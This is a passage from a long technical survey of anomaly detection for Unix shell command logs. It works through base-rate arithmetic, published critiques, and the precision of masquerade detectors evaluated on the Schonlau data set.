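Pre-training also affects which commands are new to a model. The models of Lin, Li, and Liu and Buford were trained only on command lines, so "unseen" still means absent from those logs. Otsu and colleagues instead start with Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model, and tune it on benign log entries. A general model's training text probably includes manuals, tutorials and published attack code. The tuned model may therefore give a fairly low anomaly score to a database tool that is new to a company, which helps avoid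 a false alarm, but also to a reverse-shell command copied from a public website.

A language model that predicts normal behaviour more accurately can be worse at detecting anomalies. When Fournier and colleagues widened their network and increased it from two layers to six, its prediction error on normal system calls, measured as cross-entropy (the average surprisal), fell from 0.907 to 0.719. But the larger models were poor at detecting novel behaviour because they gave a high likelihood to everything, including the misconfigured and overloaded servers they were meant to detect, so Fournier and colleagues went back to the smaller models.

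## Why a rare command is weak evidence of an attack

Even a perfect model of normal activity would rank some harmless commands above attacks. Surprisal measures how improbable a command is in ordinary work. To judge whether an attack is under way, an analyst also needs to know how probable the command is in an attack and how common attacks are.

### Half of a ratio

Let $x$ be whatever the detector observes, such as a command, a block or a session. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

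$$P(\text{attack}\mid x) = \frac{P(\text{attack})\,P(x\mid \text{attack})}{P(x)}$$

The same formula holds with "benign" in place of "attack". Dividing one by the other cancels $P(x)$:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})} \times \frac{P(x\mid \text{attack})}{P(x\mid \text{benign})}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of an attack once someone has seen $x$. The prior odds, which come next, depend only on the base rate. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. An anomaly score estimates only its denominator, $P(x\mid\text{benign})$. (A model trained on raw logs strictly estimates $P(x)$, but the two are almost equal when attacks are very rare.)

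Suppose an administrator runs `pgloader`, which loads data from other databases into PostgreSQL, for the first time, and that this command makes up one in a million commands in both ordinary work and attacks. `whoami`, which prints the name of the current account, is far more common. Administrators run it to check which account they are using, and intruders run it to find out whose account they have got into. The table uses invented shares for `whoami` of one in 1,000 benign commands and one in 10 attack commands, and sets the prior odds of an attack at 1 to 50,000.

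| Command | Share of benign commands | Share of attack commands | Surprisal | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pgloader`, new to the site | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 | 1 to 50,000 |
| One user's home-made script | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.01 | 1 to 5,000,000 |
| `whoami` | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10.0 bits | 100 | 1 to 500 |

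A detector with a threshold of 15 bits flags `pgloader`, which doesn't change the odds of an attack, and passes `whoami`, which raises them a hundredfold. The home-made script also scores higher than `whoami`, although it should make an analyst less suspicious. Even `whoami` only brings the odds to 1 in 500, so it would make a poor alarm by itself.

Longer sequences widen the difference between surprisal and evidence of an attack. Ten new tools at 19.9 bits each add up to 199 bits of surprisal, but if each has a likelihood ratio of 1, their combined ratio is also 1. If three commands with a ratio of 100 each were independent, their ratios would multiply to 1,000,000 and bring the odds of an attack to 20 to 1. In practice they aren't independent, because an administrator fixing a permissions problem tends to run several such commands in a row, so the true ratio is smaller.

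The figures for the home-made script come from an example by Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*. NIDES, an intrusion detector that SRI International developed for the US Navy, kept a profile of each user and scored departures from it. Javitz and Valdes knew that the likelihood ratio was the better score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from the 1930s, shows that when both probability distributions are known, the best test ranks outcomes by their ratio. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of a user's normal activity, a detector would flag the outcomes with the highest ratios until they made up 0.1% of that activity.

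They deliberately left out the numerator, and call this probably the most influential decision in the design. They had too few records of real intrusions to estimate it, and they did not believe that other users' ordinary work was a reasonable substitute. They also pointed out that future intrusions may not resemble past ones, which is the best defence of anomaly detection.

Leaving out the numerator still implies an assumption about attackers. If $P(x\mid\text{attack})$ is the same for every $x$, surprisal gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio. Surprisal is therefore the ideal score against an intruder who picks commands at random from everything the machine can run. Javitz and Valdes expected their own statistic to do particularly well against such a flat distribution, but they did not think real misuse was flat. They warned that the best procedure for detecting flat misuse might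 be very poor at detecting actual misuse.

Novelty as a category may have a high likelihood ratio, and that ratio can be measured even if nobody can estimate the ratio for one particular new command. Suppose 30% of attack commands and 0.3% of benign commands are new to the profile. Novelty then has a ratio of 100, which makes it as useful as `whoami` in the table. In a month when the site is moving to a new database system, the benign share might rise to 3%, which cuts the ratio to 10. Novelty is therefore weaker evidence of an attack during periods when administrators run many new commands.

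### What a perfect model still leaves out

*Statistical Foundations of Audit Trail Analysis for the Detection of Computer Misuse* (Helman and Liepins, 1993) treats a log as the output of two random processes, one legitimate and one for misuse. It proves that the difference between their probability densities limits how accurate any detector can be. If a thief and an administrator type the same `pg_dump` and `scp` lines with the same frequency, no analysis of those lines can tell them apart. Recording other attributes of the session, such as the hour or the machine it came from, might distinguish them. The paper therefore recommends choosing the recorded attributes carefully, but it shows that finding the best choice exactly is computationally intractable even for its simplest criterion.

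Nor can a program work out what attacks look like by studying a large unlabelled log. Such a log is a mixture,

$$p_{\text{all}} = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{benign}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the small share of attacks. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that many different pairs of distributions add up to the same mixture, so knowing the whole does not reveal the attack part without some prior assumption about it. Its illustration is a data set with a dense cluster and some scattered points, where either could be the anomalies. A shell log can easily contain both. Thousands of nearly identical commands might be a monitoring job or a stolen account mining cryptocurrency, and the scattered one-off commands might be repairs or an intruder looking around. According to the same paper, a simple model would probably give the cluster the higher anomaly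 score, while a more flexible one would pick out the scattered points.

For continuous data, even the ranking of outliers depends on the scale of measurement. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, even when the true probability density is known, an invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can reverse which points look improbable. Suppose the density of file transfer sizes is 0.01 per megabyte at 10 megabytes and 0.0002 per megabyte at 1,000 megabytes, so the large transfer looks 50 times less normal. Converting the sizes to natural logarithms multiplies each density by the size, giving 0.1 and 0.2, so the small transfer now looks less normal.

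Le Lan and Dinh's proof does not apply directly to the surprisal of a command, because commands are discrete and renaming them all would not change their probabilities. It is more relevant to embeddings, where stretching some directions changes which command lines are far from the rest. They conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies should state what prior knowledge makes low density suspicious.

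*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested outlier detection in image classifiers by measuring how far each image's internal representation lay from those of the training images. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular set of foreign images from normal ones raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, and nobody can choose them without knowing what the outliers will be. The paper also found that models that fit normal images better sometimes detected foreign ones less well, much as Fournier and colleagues found with larger models of system calls. The effects may differ in size for command lines, but command detectors also have to work without knowing in advance what the outliers will be.

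### Two intrusions in a million records

Prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio, but people tend to neglect them. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 of the 9,999 healthy people also test positive. Ignoring how common the disease is when judging the result is the *base-rate fallacy*.

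Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few tens of Unix workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, an estimate based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave on SunOS, a version of Unix. Twenty records in a million belong to intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the precision is

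$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.00002\,d}{0.00002\,d + 0.99998\,f}$$

Axelsson defines an "event" as ten records in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the article. The site therefore has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

| False-alarm rate per event | False alarms per day | Precision if $d$ = 100% | Precision if $d$ = 70% |
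|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Axelsson gives the 66%, 58% and 2% figures; the rest follow from the same formula. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one benign event in a thousand, 98% of its alarms are still false. A tenfold increase in false alarms lowers precision far more than missing 30% of intrusions does. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

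An alarm has a likelihood ratio of $d/f$, where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. If the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 50,000, an alarm with a ratio of 100,000 raises them to 2 to 1, and one with a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 50. This arithmetic does not depend on Unix or on human users, so it also applies to command detectors and AI agents once someone has measured the rates.

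In this scenario, the absence of an alarm adds very little information. A random event has a 99.998% chance of being benign before the detector checks it. If a detector that catches 70% of intrusions raises no alarm, that chance rises to about 99.9994%. Axelsson sees no cause for concern in such numbers, but they are high because attacks are rare.

It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. If the same is true in computer security, the site's security officer might ignore a detector with 2% precision even with time to investigate all 102 alarms.

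Axelsson also compared the requirement of one false alarm per 100,000 events with published test results, using the most favorable figures when a study gave a range. Several detectors, including the two anomaly detectors that Helman and Liepins tested, had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between about one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be genuine in this scenario. A few others came close to the requirement, including the hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tried on system calls.

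Even the good results may overstate how well detectors perform. The largest evaluation Axelsson discusses was run by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detectors, which used signatures, missed many more attacks when the attacks were new to them, but raised no more false alarms than before. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not rise because the testers had varied the attacks but not the benign background activity, so the detectors never faced a "novel, but benign, situation". The data needed to check this were not available. If he was right, the test included no novel administrative work and so could not measure how often such work causes false alarms.

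### Counting records or people

Axelsson acknowledges that his scenario suits short attacks better than masqueraders. Some anomaly detectors try to tell users apart, and a masquerader may leave many more than ten records. If the two intruders each leave 1,000 records, the base rate per record rises a hundredfold to 2 in 1,000. A detector that catches every intrusion record, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 records, then has a precision of about 67% instead of 2%.

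The improvement may not help the person who has to respond. The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the 2,000 true ones. If the site has 24 users and the false alarms fall evenly on the 22 innocent ones, each of them gets about 45 a day. The detector then flags every user, so its precision counted by person is 2 in 24, or 8%, which is the same as the base rate.

Javitz and Valdes distinguish two ways of stating a false-alarm rate, per audit record and per user-day. The user-day rate is the probability that the detector flags a normal user at some point in an average day, and multiplying it by the number of users gives a rough measure of the security officer's wasted effort. NIDES used only the per-record rate at the time. The two rates can be very different for the same detector. Axelsson's 100,000 daily events come to about 4,200 for each of 24 users. If errors are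 independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events produces at least one false alarm on about 4% of user-days, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 does so on about 98%.

However, errors on shell activity are unlikely to be independent. If an administrator's first database migration produces all 100 of the day's false alarms, the officer can dismiss them all after talking to one person. The precision is 2% when counted by event, but two of the three flagged users are intruders. NIDES made some use of this clustering. Its scores summarised recent behaviour and so rose and fell slowly, and it notified the officer only when the alert level changed. A site that expects bursts of new administrative work should therefore probably group alarms by session or by task before judging a detector. With grouping, though, an officer who dismisses the migration as a whole might also dismiss an intruder's commands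 in the middle of it.

The base rate must be realistic whatever unit is used. Two attempted intrusions a day on 24 accounts is a very high rate if each means that someone has taken over an account. Suppose instead that one account is taken over each year. Over 250 working days, the 24 accounts produce 6,000 user-days, only one of which is an attack. A false-alarm rate of 4% per user-day produces about 240 false alarms a year, and the precision falls to 0.4% even with perfect detection.

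### Are attacks unusual, and is the unusual an attack?

Gates and Taylor identify nine assumptions that researchers commonly make about anomaly detection and dispute all of them for networks. The last column of the table covers whether each objection also applies to shell activity on a single machine.

| Assumption | Objection on networks | On a single machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Attackers can hide in varied traffic | Applies to insiders and careful intruders |
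| Attacks are rare | Hostile scans are constant | Weaker: an intruder needs access to a shell first |
| Anomalous activity is malicious | Faults and new protocols look odd too | Applies: novel administration |
| Attack-free training data exist | Live traffic always contains attacks | Weaker, unless an intruder is already there |
| Simulated data are representative | They have too little variety | Applies to scripted "normal" users |
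| Traffic is static | It changes constantly | Applies: drift |
| False-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | They mean thousands of alerts a day | Applies wherever the log is large |
| "Malicious" means the same everywhere | It depends on site policy | Applies |
| Administrators can interpret anomalies | They have no time | Partly: a command is readable, but reading takes time |

Axelsson's scenario shows that the third assumption, that anomalies are attacks, can fail badly even when the first holds and every attack is anomalous. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, 98% of the anomalies are harmless. Gates and Taylor say that researchers admit this when they report false positives but still design detectors as if administrators would want to hear about every anomaly.

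Their evidence that an anomaly need not be an attack comes from surveys of the causes of network anomalies. A 1990 study traced the anomalies in a computer science department's network to a broadcast storm (a flood of messages that machines keep setting off in one another), a faulty machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of which was malicious. A 2005 study identified eight types of anomaly, of which only four were potentially malicious. Because it counted types rather than events, it does not show that half of all anomalies are attacks.

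Gates and Taylor are more willing to accept Denning's assumption for single machines. They write that it "was perhaps correct in 1987", when the main concern was intrusion into one system, and that most anomalies on a single system might be malicious, depending on its operating system and applications. They offer no measurements for either claim. Javitz and Valdes, who were building a detector for this setting in 1994, wrote that users change their behaviour, sometimes abruptly, and that false alerts would tend to outnumber true ones because at least 99% of activity on a typical system is legitimate. This was a general expectation and not a count of investigated alarms, but it comes from people who had worked on the problem, and it agrees with Axelsson's arithmetic. Gates and Taylor therefore seem to accept too much, at least for accounts that people use for varied work.

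Gates and Taylor argue that attacks are common on the open internet. One day's logs at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California contained about 8 million connection attempts from 138 machines scanning its network, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on this traffic may treat scanning as normal. Shell logs mostly avoid this problem, because a scan never reaches a shell. But the rarer attacks are in the logs, the less likely an alarm is to be right, because the prior odds of an attack are lower even though the training data is cleaner.

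An attacker who knows roughly what is normal can also keep to ordinary commands, which lowers the detection rate but does not change the number of false alarms.

### Similarity, novelty and the semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was popular among researchers but rarely used on working networks, when machine learning had succeeded at many other tasks. Their main answer was that learning algorithms are much better at recognising things similar to what they have seen than at finding things that do not belong. An online shop recommends books by finding customers with similar purchases, and a spam filter learns from many examples of both unwanted and wanted messages. An anomaly detector has examples of normal activity only and must treat everything else as suspect, which is the closed-world assumption that Lane and Brodley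 made about users.

Anomaly detection methods may be better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding entirely new ones, which is the opposite of how researchers usually advertise them. An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates this. It used an image classifier trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the third class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A detector trained on examples of attacks should likewise recognise similar attacks, but there is little reason to expect it to recognise an attack that looks more like administrative work.

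Sommer and Paxson also stress the harm that mistakes can do. A bad book recommendation wastes a second or two of the customer's time, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Intrusion detection therefore needs far lower error rates than the fields it borrowed its methods from.

Even a correct anomaly report may not help the person who receives it. Sommer and Paxson use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between finding that some activity is unusual and explaining what it means for the operator. Suppose a detector gives a session a reconstruction error of 230. The administrator can see that the session was unlike most others, but not whether someone stole data or which rule they broke. Answering those questions depends partly on local policy.

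Their paper is about network traffic, but most of its argument also applies to shell logs. Attack examples are as scarce, errors are as serious, and local policy matters as much. The objection about the variety of traffic applies less generally. It fits administrators and developers well, but it fits poorly for a service account that runs one program all day.

The semantic gap is in some ways narrower on a single machine than on a network. An analyst who reads `pg_dump -Fc shop > shop.dump` knows that someone copied a database, whereas an unusual distribution of packet sizes could have many causes. The analyst can also ask the person who typed the command. But the command does not show whether the copy was authorised.

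Javitz and Valdes had already made a related demand, that a host detector's alert include enough information for the officer to see why it had occurred, such as which commands were new and which usual ones were missing. They were wary of factor analysis, a technique related to PCA, because it mixes measurements in ways that are hard to separate afterwards. Embedding-based scores have the same drawback, whereas a token-level surprisal can at least be traced to the word that caused it.

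### Narrower targets, local rules and reading lists

All these critics still see some use for outliers. Gates and Taylor suggest first deciding which malicious activities matter, then working out which of their features would look anomalous and looking only for those. Sommer and Paxson also recommend a narrow scope. A narrow target supplies the missing numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the outlier during an attack. Suppose a web server's account normally runs only the server program, and attackers who break into the server usually start a shell from it. If a shell appears in half of such attacks but in only one benign session in a million, the ratio is 500,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 50,000 into 10 to 1. However, this approach only works for attacks that somebody has thought of in advance.

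Where local policy requires change requests, they can supply evidence that is not in the commands. For illustration, if 90% of genuine migrations and 1% of thefts have an approved request, finding one divides the odds of theft by 90, and finding none multiplies them by about 10 (99% divided by 10%). The 1% figure assumes that a thief can't easily file a request. The check is more useful for planned work than for emergency repairs, which often have no paperwork until afterwards.

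Another option is to delay the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too expensive when hackers are a small share of users, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It derives an optimal time to wait before acting. It also proposes a simpler rule, which did better in simulations than several common policies.

Waiting gives analysts time to collect more evidence. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm raises the odds of an attack from Axelsson's prior to about 1 to 71, and a second independent alarm raises them to about 10 to 1. But repeated alarms about a migration are not independent, and a real intruder can use the delay to complete the attack.

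An outlier score needs the least accuracy when it is used only to decide which sessions a person reads first. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day and an analyst can read 50 of them. If the analyst picked sessions at random, they would find one of every 200 attacks. If the score ranks 70% of attacks among the day's top 50 sessions, the analyst finds 140 times as many as by random selection. With one attack every ten days, that still means reading about 700 sessions for each attack found. This may be acceptable if a session takes a minute to read and nobody treats a high rank as an accusation. It would be intolerable if every high score locked an account or woke someone at night.

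## Experiments that insert one user's commands into another's history

Estimating a command detector's precision requires measuring its error rates. According to Maxion and Townsend's *Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis* (2004), most research on detecting masqueraders uses a single data set, which Schonlau and colleagues collected for their 2001 comparison of six detectors and then made public. The data set contains no known attacks, and its "intrusions" are ordinary commands copied from one user's history into another's.

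### Fifty accounts and twenty masqueraders

Schonlau and colleagues recorded the first 15,000 commands of each of about 70 Unix users, without the commands' arguments. This took a few days for some users and several months for others. They picked 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders. They divided each target's record into 150 blocks of 100 commands, using the first 50 blocks to train the profile and the other 100 for testing.

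A random process placed the masqueraders. After each clean test block, a masquerader had a 1% chance of taking over the next one and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for each further block. Clean stretches therefore last about 100 blocks on average and masquerades about five, so masquerades should make up roughly 5 blocks in 105, or 4.8%. The actual draw produced 40 masquerades, which made up 4.74% of the data, and left 21 accounts with none. Half the masquerades lasted four blocks or fewer, and three lasted between 20 and 22.

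The analysts did not know where the masqueraders were or how many there were. They knew the two probabilities but were not allowed to use them. They ran the experiment only once, to avoid any appearance of picking the best of several runs. DuMouchel had earlier reported that the Bayes factor caught about 78% of inserted blocks with 6.6% false alarms, whereas in the blinded experiment it caught 69.3% with 6.7%. These precautions may explain the lower detection rate, but so could a different draw of masqueraders.

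### What the six detectors achieved

The two middle columns of the table give the published error rates. The precision figures follow from those rates by Bayes' theorem, first at the experiment's own base rate and then at one masquerade block in 10,000.

| Method | False alarms | Missed masquerade blocks | Precision at 4.74% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 60.6% | 58% | 1 in 360 |
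| Bayes one-step Markov | 6.7% | 30.7% | 34% | 1 in 970 |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | 3.2% | 50.7% | 43% | 1 in 650 |
| Compression | 5.0% | 65.8% | 25% | 1 in 1,460 |
| Sequence-Match | 3.7% | 63.2% | 33% | 1 in 1,010 |
| IPAM | 2.7% | 58.9% | 43% | 1 in 660 |

The 5,000 test blocks include about 237 from masqueraders and 4,763 from the owners. The uniqueness score flagged about 93 masquerade blocks and 67 of the owners' blocks, so 58% of its alarms were right. The one-step Markov method caught about 164 masquerade blocks but also flagged about 319 of the owners' blocks, so 34% of its alarms were right.

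A security officer might tolerate a detector whose alarms are correct about half the time, but that figure depends on a base rate set by two probabilities that Schonlau and colleagues call arbitrary. If masquerades average five blocks, a base rate of 1 block in 10,000 means one masquerade in every 5 million commands. At that rate, the best of the six methods would raise about 355 false alarms for every correct one, for the reason Axelsson gave.

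Schonlau and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% with the first four methods in the table, but none of them achieved it. They set the uniqueness threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out training commands. About 1% of the users' earlier work therefore exceeded it, compared with 1.4% of their later blocks. They set the compression threshold similarly, and 5% of later blocks exceeded it, partly because of how the method updated itself. A site that sets its threshold on last month's logs can evidently get several times as many alarms as it planned for, even if nobody attacks it.

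Adjusting the thresholds trades missed masquerades for false alarms. For the best methods, a false-alarm rate of 1% meant missing about 70% of masquerade blocks, and reducing the misses to 30% meant accepting about 5% false alarms. Counting whole masquerades instead of blocks gives slightly better results. With false alarms held at 1%, most methods caught between 15% and 30% of masquerades in the first block, and had caught 40% to 50% of those that lasted about ten blocks, or a thousand commands.

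When a masquerader was present, the team's own four methods often either all raised an alarm or all missed the intruder. Their false alarms tended to fall on different accounts, although they sometimes wrongly flagged the same person. Requiring two methods to agree should therefore remove more false alarms than correct ones, but it would not help catch the masqueraders that every method missed.

False alarms often came in long runs, as one would expect if the owner had started a new project or installed a new script that set off alarms for as long as it was in use. But a run could equally well be familiar work in unfamiliar proportions, such as a week of nothing but testing. Nobody asked the owners what they had been doing, and the log doesn't include command arguments, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

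Normal use of these accounts included commands that only one person ran. These were almost half of all distinct commands but made up 3.0% of everything run, or about three in an average block of 100. Commands with five users or fewer made up 8.3%. Each command that only one person ran was new to that person's history at some point, and the uniqueness score gives the most weight to that kind of command.

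### Authorship and harm

The false-alarm rates are more trustworthy evidence about real systems than the detection rates, because they come from real people's work scored against their own earlier work. Each owner's 10,000 test commands would produce between one and seven false alarms, depending on the method. These rates directly measure how often legitimate activity differs enough from its profile to look like somebody else's, at least among the users of one site.

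The detection rates measure how well a program can tell one user's commands from another's. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, by Ben Salem and Stolfo, describes much of the earlier work as "author identification" and points out that mixing users' data does not represent deliberate wrongdoing. If one of the 50 targets had taken over a project from one of the 20 masqueraders, the log could have contained the same commands in the same place, and the program should not have raised an alarm.

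Schonlau and colleagues argued that using ordinary users' commands made their test a worst case. They reasoned that a real masquerader would probably do something unusual, and that it is easier to tell unusual activity from normal activity than to tell several normal patterns apart. Using ordinary users also avoids building in assumptions about attackers' behavior that would have made detection easier.

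The argument works better for an intruder who spends an afternoon running strange tools than for a thief who needs three commands. The experiment had no mixed blocks, so every masquerade gave the detector at least 100 consecutive commands from the wrong person. Someone who sits down at an unlocked terminal, copies a file and leaves contributes three commands to a block in which the other 97 belong to the owner, and the test was too easy to represent that case. Schonlau and colleagues chose whole blocks for convenience and did not expect the choice to matter much, which is reasonable for the long masquerades they had in mind.

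The detectors may not have recognised even authorship, because scripts produced some of the logged commands. The masquerader who kept repeating `sed`, `ln`, `sh` was very probably running one. A detector that separates two users may be separating their installation scripts and login files, which an administrator can quickly change for everybody. *Masquerade Detection via Customized Grammars* (2005) describes a method that extracts repeated command sequences and identifies scripts that several users share. This helps to reduce false alarms, but the method cannot identify a new script this way until other users run it too.

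### Profiles that go stale

Lane and Brodley had studied changing habits before the blinded experiment. In *Sequence Matching and Learning in Anomaly Detection for Computer Security*, they defended their closed-world assumption partly by appealing to vocabulary rather than users' behaviour, arguing that the words "anomaly" and "unusual" imply a sign of trouble. Their experiments in the same paper showed how much users differ. Of the four measures they tried, a plain count of matching commands was the best at recognising one user and the worst at recognising another.

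By the time of *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification* (1998), Lane and Brodley accepted that an unknown pattern might come from an intruder or from the owner changing tasks. They described drift on several time scales, from a break to read email while writing an article to a change of research focus over several months. They collected the shell histories of eight people over more than a year and built each person's profile from their first 1,000 tokens (command names, switches and the like). To simulate an attack, they took up to 15,000 tokens of the owner's activity and appended 1,000 tokens from someone else.

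Lane and Brodley set the initial thresholds to flag 2% of the owner's activity and then compared ways of adjusting them. The table shows the results for the account of "user 1" with 15,000 tokens of the owner's history. They chose their examples to show typical and extreme behaviour, so these results are not averages over the eight users.

| How the thresholds were set | Owner flagged | User 2 flagged | User 4 flagged | User 6 flagged |
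|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole history | 19.1% | 6.9% | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| From the latest 1,000 tokens | 48.7% | 96.3% | 79.4% | 97.7% |
| Initial thresholds, shifted with the trend in scores | 15.8% | 17.0% | 66.8% | 95.3% |

With thresholds from the whole history, the detector flagged the owner almost three times as often as it flagged user 2, so an alarm on that account would, if anything, have been evidence that user 2 was not at the keyboard. Thresholds from recent activity caught nearly everything user 2 and user 6 did, but they also flagged about half of the owner's own work. Thresholds that followed the trend were the best compromise, although the owner's false-alarm rate was still about eight times the intended 2%.

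A detector could also adapt by adding new sequences to the profile, but adding unfamiliar ones might teach it to accept an intruder. Lane and Brodley therefore added only sequences that the current profile already accepted as normal. For "user 5", two methods that selected which accepted sequences to store accepted only 57.9% and 62.9% of the owner's activity, while a profile frozen after the first 1,000 tokens accepted 80.8%. Their explanation is that if a profile does not cover some change in the user's work, everything associated with the change is lost and the thresholds tighten around what remains.

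For "user 2", the same kind of updating did help the owner. One of the selective methods accepted 96.5% of the owner's activity, compared with 82.9% for the frozen profile, but detection of user 3's commands fell from 96.1% to 52.9%.

Schonlau and colleagues ran into a similar problem. To keep masqueraders out of the profile, they did not update it with blocks that had scored high. This tended to lower the average score of the remaining data and the thresholds calculated from it, until "normal variation in the scores starts looking like a masquerading attempt." The compression method was affected most. Compression and Sequence-Match did better without updating, while the uniqueness and multistep Markov methods did better with it.

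This is a particular problem for new administrative work. If a detector flags an administrator's first database migration and, for safety, leaves it out of the profile, later migrations will look just as novel. Migrations can enter the profile only if the detector accepts some outliers unchecked, or if a person reviews the alarm and records that the work was legitimate. None of these experiments included such a person.

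### Better detection at the same false-alarm rate

Maxion and Townsend kept Schonlau's data but changed the detector to naive Bayes, a method common in text classification, which ignores the order of commands. The detector compares how well the command frequencies in a block fit the owner with how well they fit everyone else. They reported a 56% relative improvement in detection at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. Naive Bayes caught 61.5% of masquerade blocks, compared with 39.4% for the uniqueness score.

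Other groups later used more elaborate methods. Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Masquerade Detection Using a Taxonomy-Based Multinomial Modeling Approach in UNIX Systems* collects the published error rates on the Schonlau data, and the precision figures are again calculated from those rates.

| Method | False alarms | Missed masquerade blocks | Precision at 4.74% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
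| Naive Bayes, with updating | 1.3% | 38.5% | 70% | 1 in 210 |
| Naive Bayes, no updating | 4.6% | 33.8% | 42% | 1 in 700 |
| Semi-global alignment | 7.7% | 24.2% | 33% | 1 in 1,020 |
| Eigen co-occurrence matrix | 3.0% | 28.0% | 54% | 1 in 420 |
| Naive Bayes with expectation maximisation | 1.3% | 25.0% | 74% | 1 in 170 |

Semi-global alignment uses an existing technique for lining up sequences that partly match. The co-occurrence method uses pairs of commands that appear near each other but are not adjacent. The last method in the table can revise its scores for earlier blocks based on later ones.

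Later methods improved detection on this data set but barely reduced false alarms. The share of missed masquerade blocks fell from 60.6% for the uniqueness score to 25.0% for the best successor, while the lowest false-alarm rate fell only from 1.4% to 1.3%. If 1 block in 10,000 were a masquerade, a detector that caught every one with a 1.3% false-alarm rate would still be right in only about 1 of every 130 alarms.

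The data set is also too small to show that a detector is good enough for such a base rate. A detector that catches 75% of masquerade blocks would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0075%, or one in about 13,000 clean blocks, for half its alarms to be right. The test data contain fewer than 5,000 clean blocks. Even with no false alarms on any of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, at which precision would be about 11%. (This uses the standard 95% bound for zero events, which assumes independent errors. With false alarms in long runs, the data say even less.)

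Maxion and Townsend were more interested in why the detector made mistakes than in the headline figure. Their "1v49" experiment compared each user with the other 49, covering far more combinations of victim and masquerader than the 40 random insertions had. They found that some victims were more vulnerable than others and some masqueraders more successful. These differences come from how much two people's habitual commands overlap, not from intent, since nobody in the data meant any harm.

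In their error analysis, Maxion and Townsend also found what they call "a serious flaw in this type of data" that hinders detection. They obtained encouraging results on blocks of 10 commands, which they consider more realistic than blocks of 100. Shorter blocks let a detector react sooner, but at the same false-alarm rate per block, blocks of 10 produce ten times as many false alarms as blocks of 100.

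### Adding the arguments back

In *Masquerade detection using enriched command lines* (2003), Maxion tested whether detection suffered from the loss of flags, arguments, aliases and shell grammar such as pipes and semicolons. This required a different data set, the Greenberg collection of full Unix command lines. Khalilian (2021) puts the resulting detection rate at 82.1%, the best of the earlier techniques in that review.

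A higher detection rate on a different group of people doesn't by itself show that the arguments made the difference, and it is no evidence of precision without the matching false-alarm rate. Still, arguments probably do help to identify people, because a person's choice of switches is distinctive. Two programmers may both run `ls` all day, but one always types `ls -la` and the other `ls -F`.

Command arguments can also help an analyst judge harm, but the experiment could not test this because its masqueraders were again ordinary users. Training a detector on full command lines may even make some false alarms worse, since every new host name or file path is another thing the owner has never typed.

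### When new commands look like the owner's

Salsbury (2010), in *Masquerade detection using fortified naive Bayes*, describes a weakness that Maxion and Kevin Killourhy found in the naive Bayes detector. It missed masquerade blocks in which more than a small share of the commands were new. Maxion and Killourhy used the term "super-masqueraders" for people who consistently escaped detection on a range of accounts, and an attacker can often become one deliberately.

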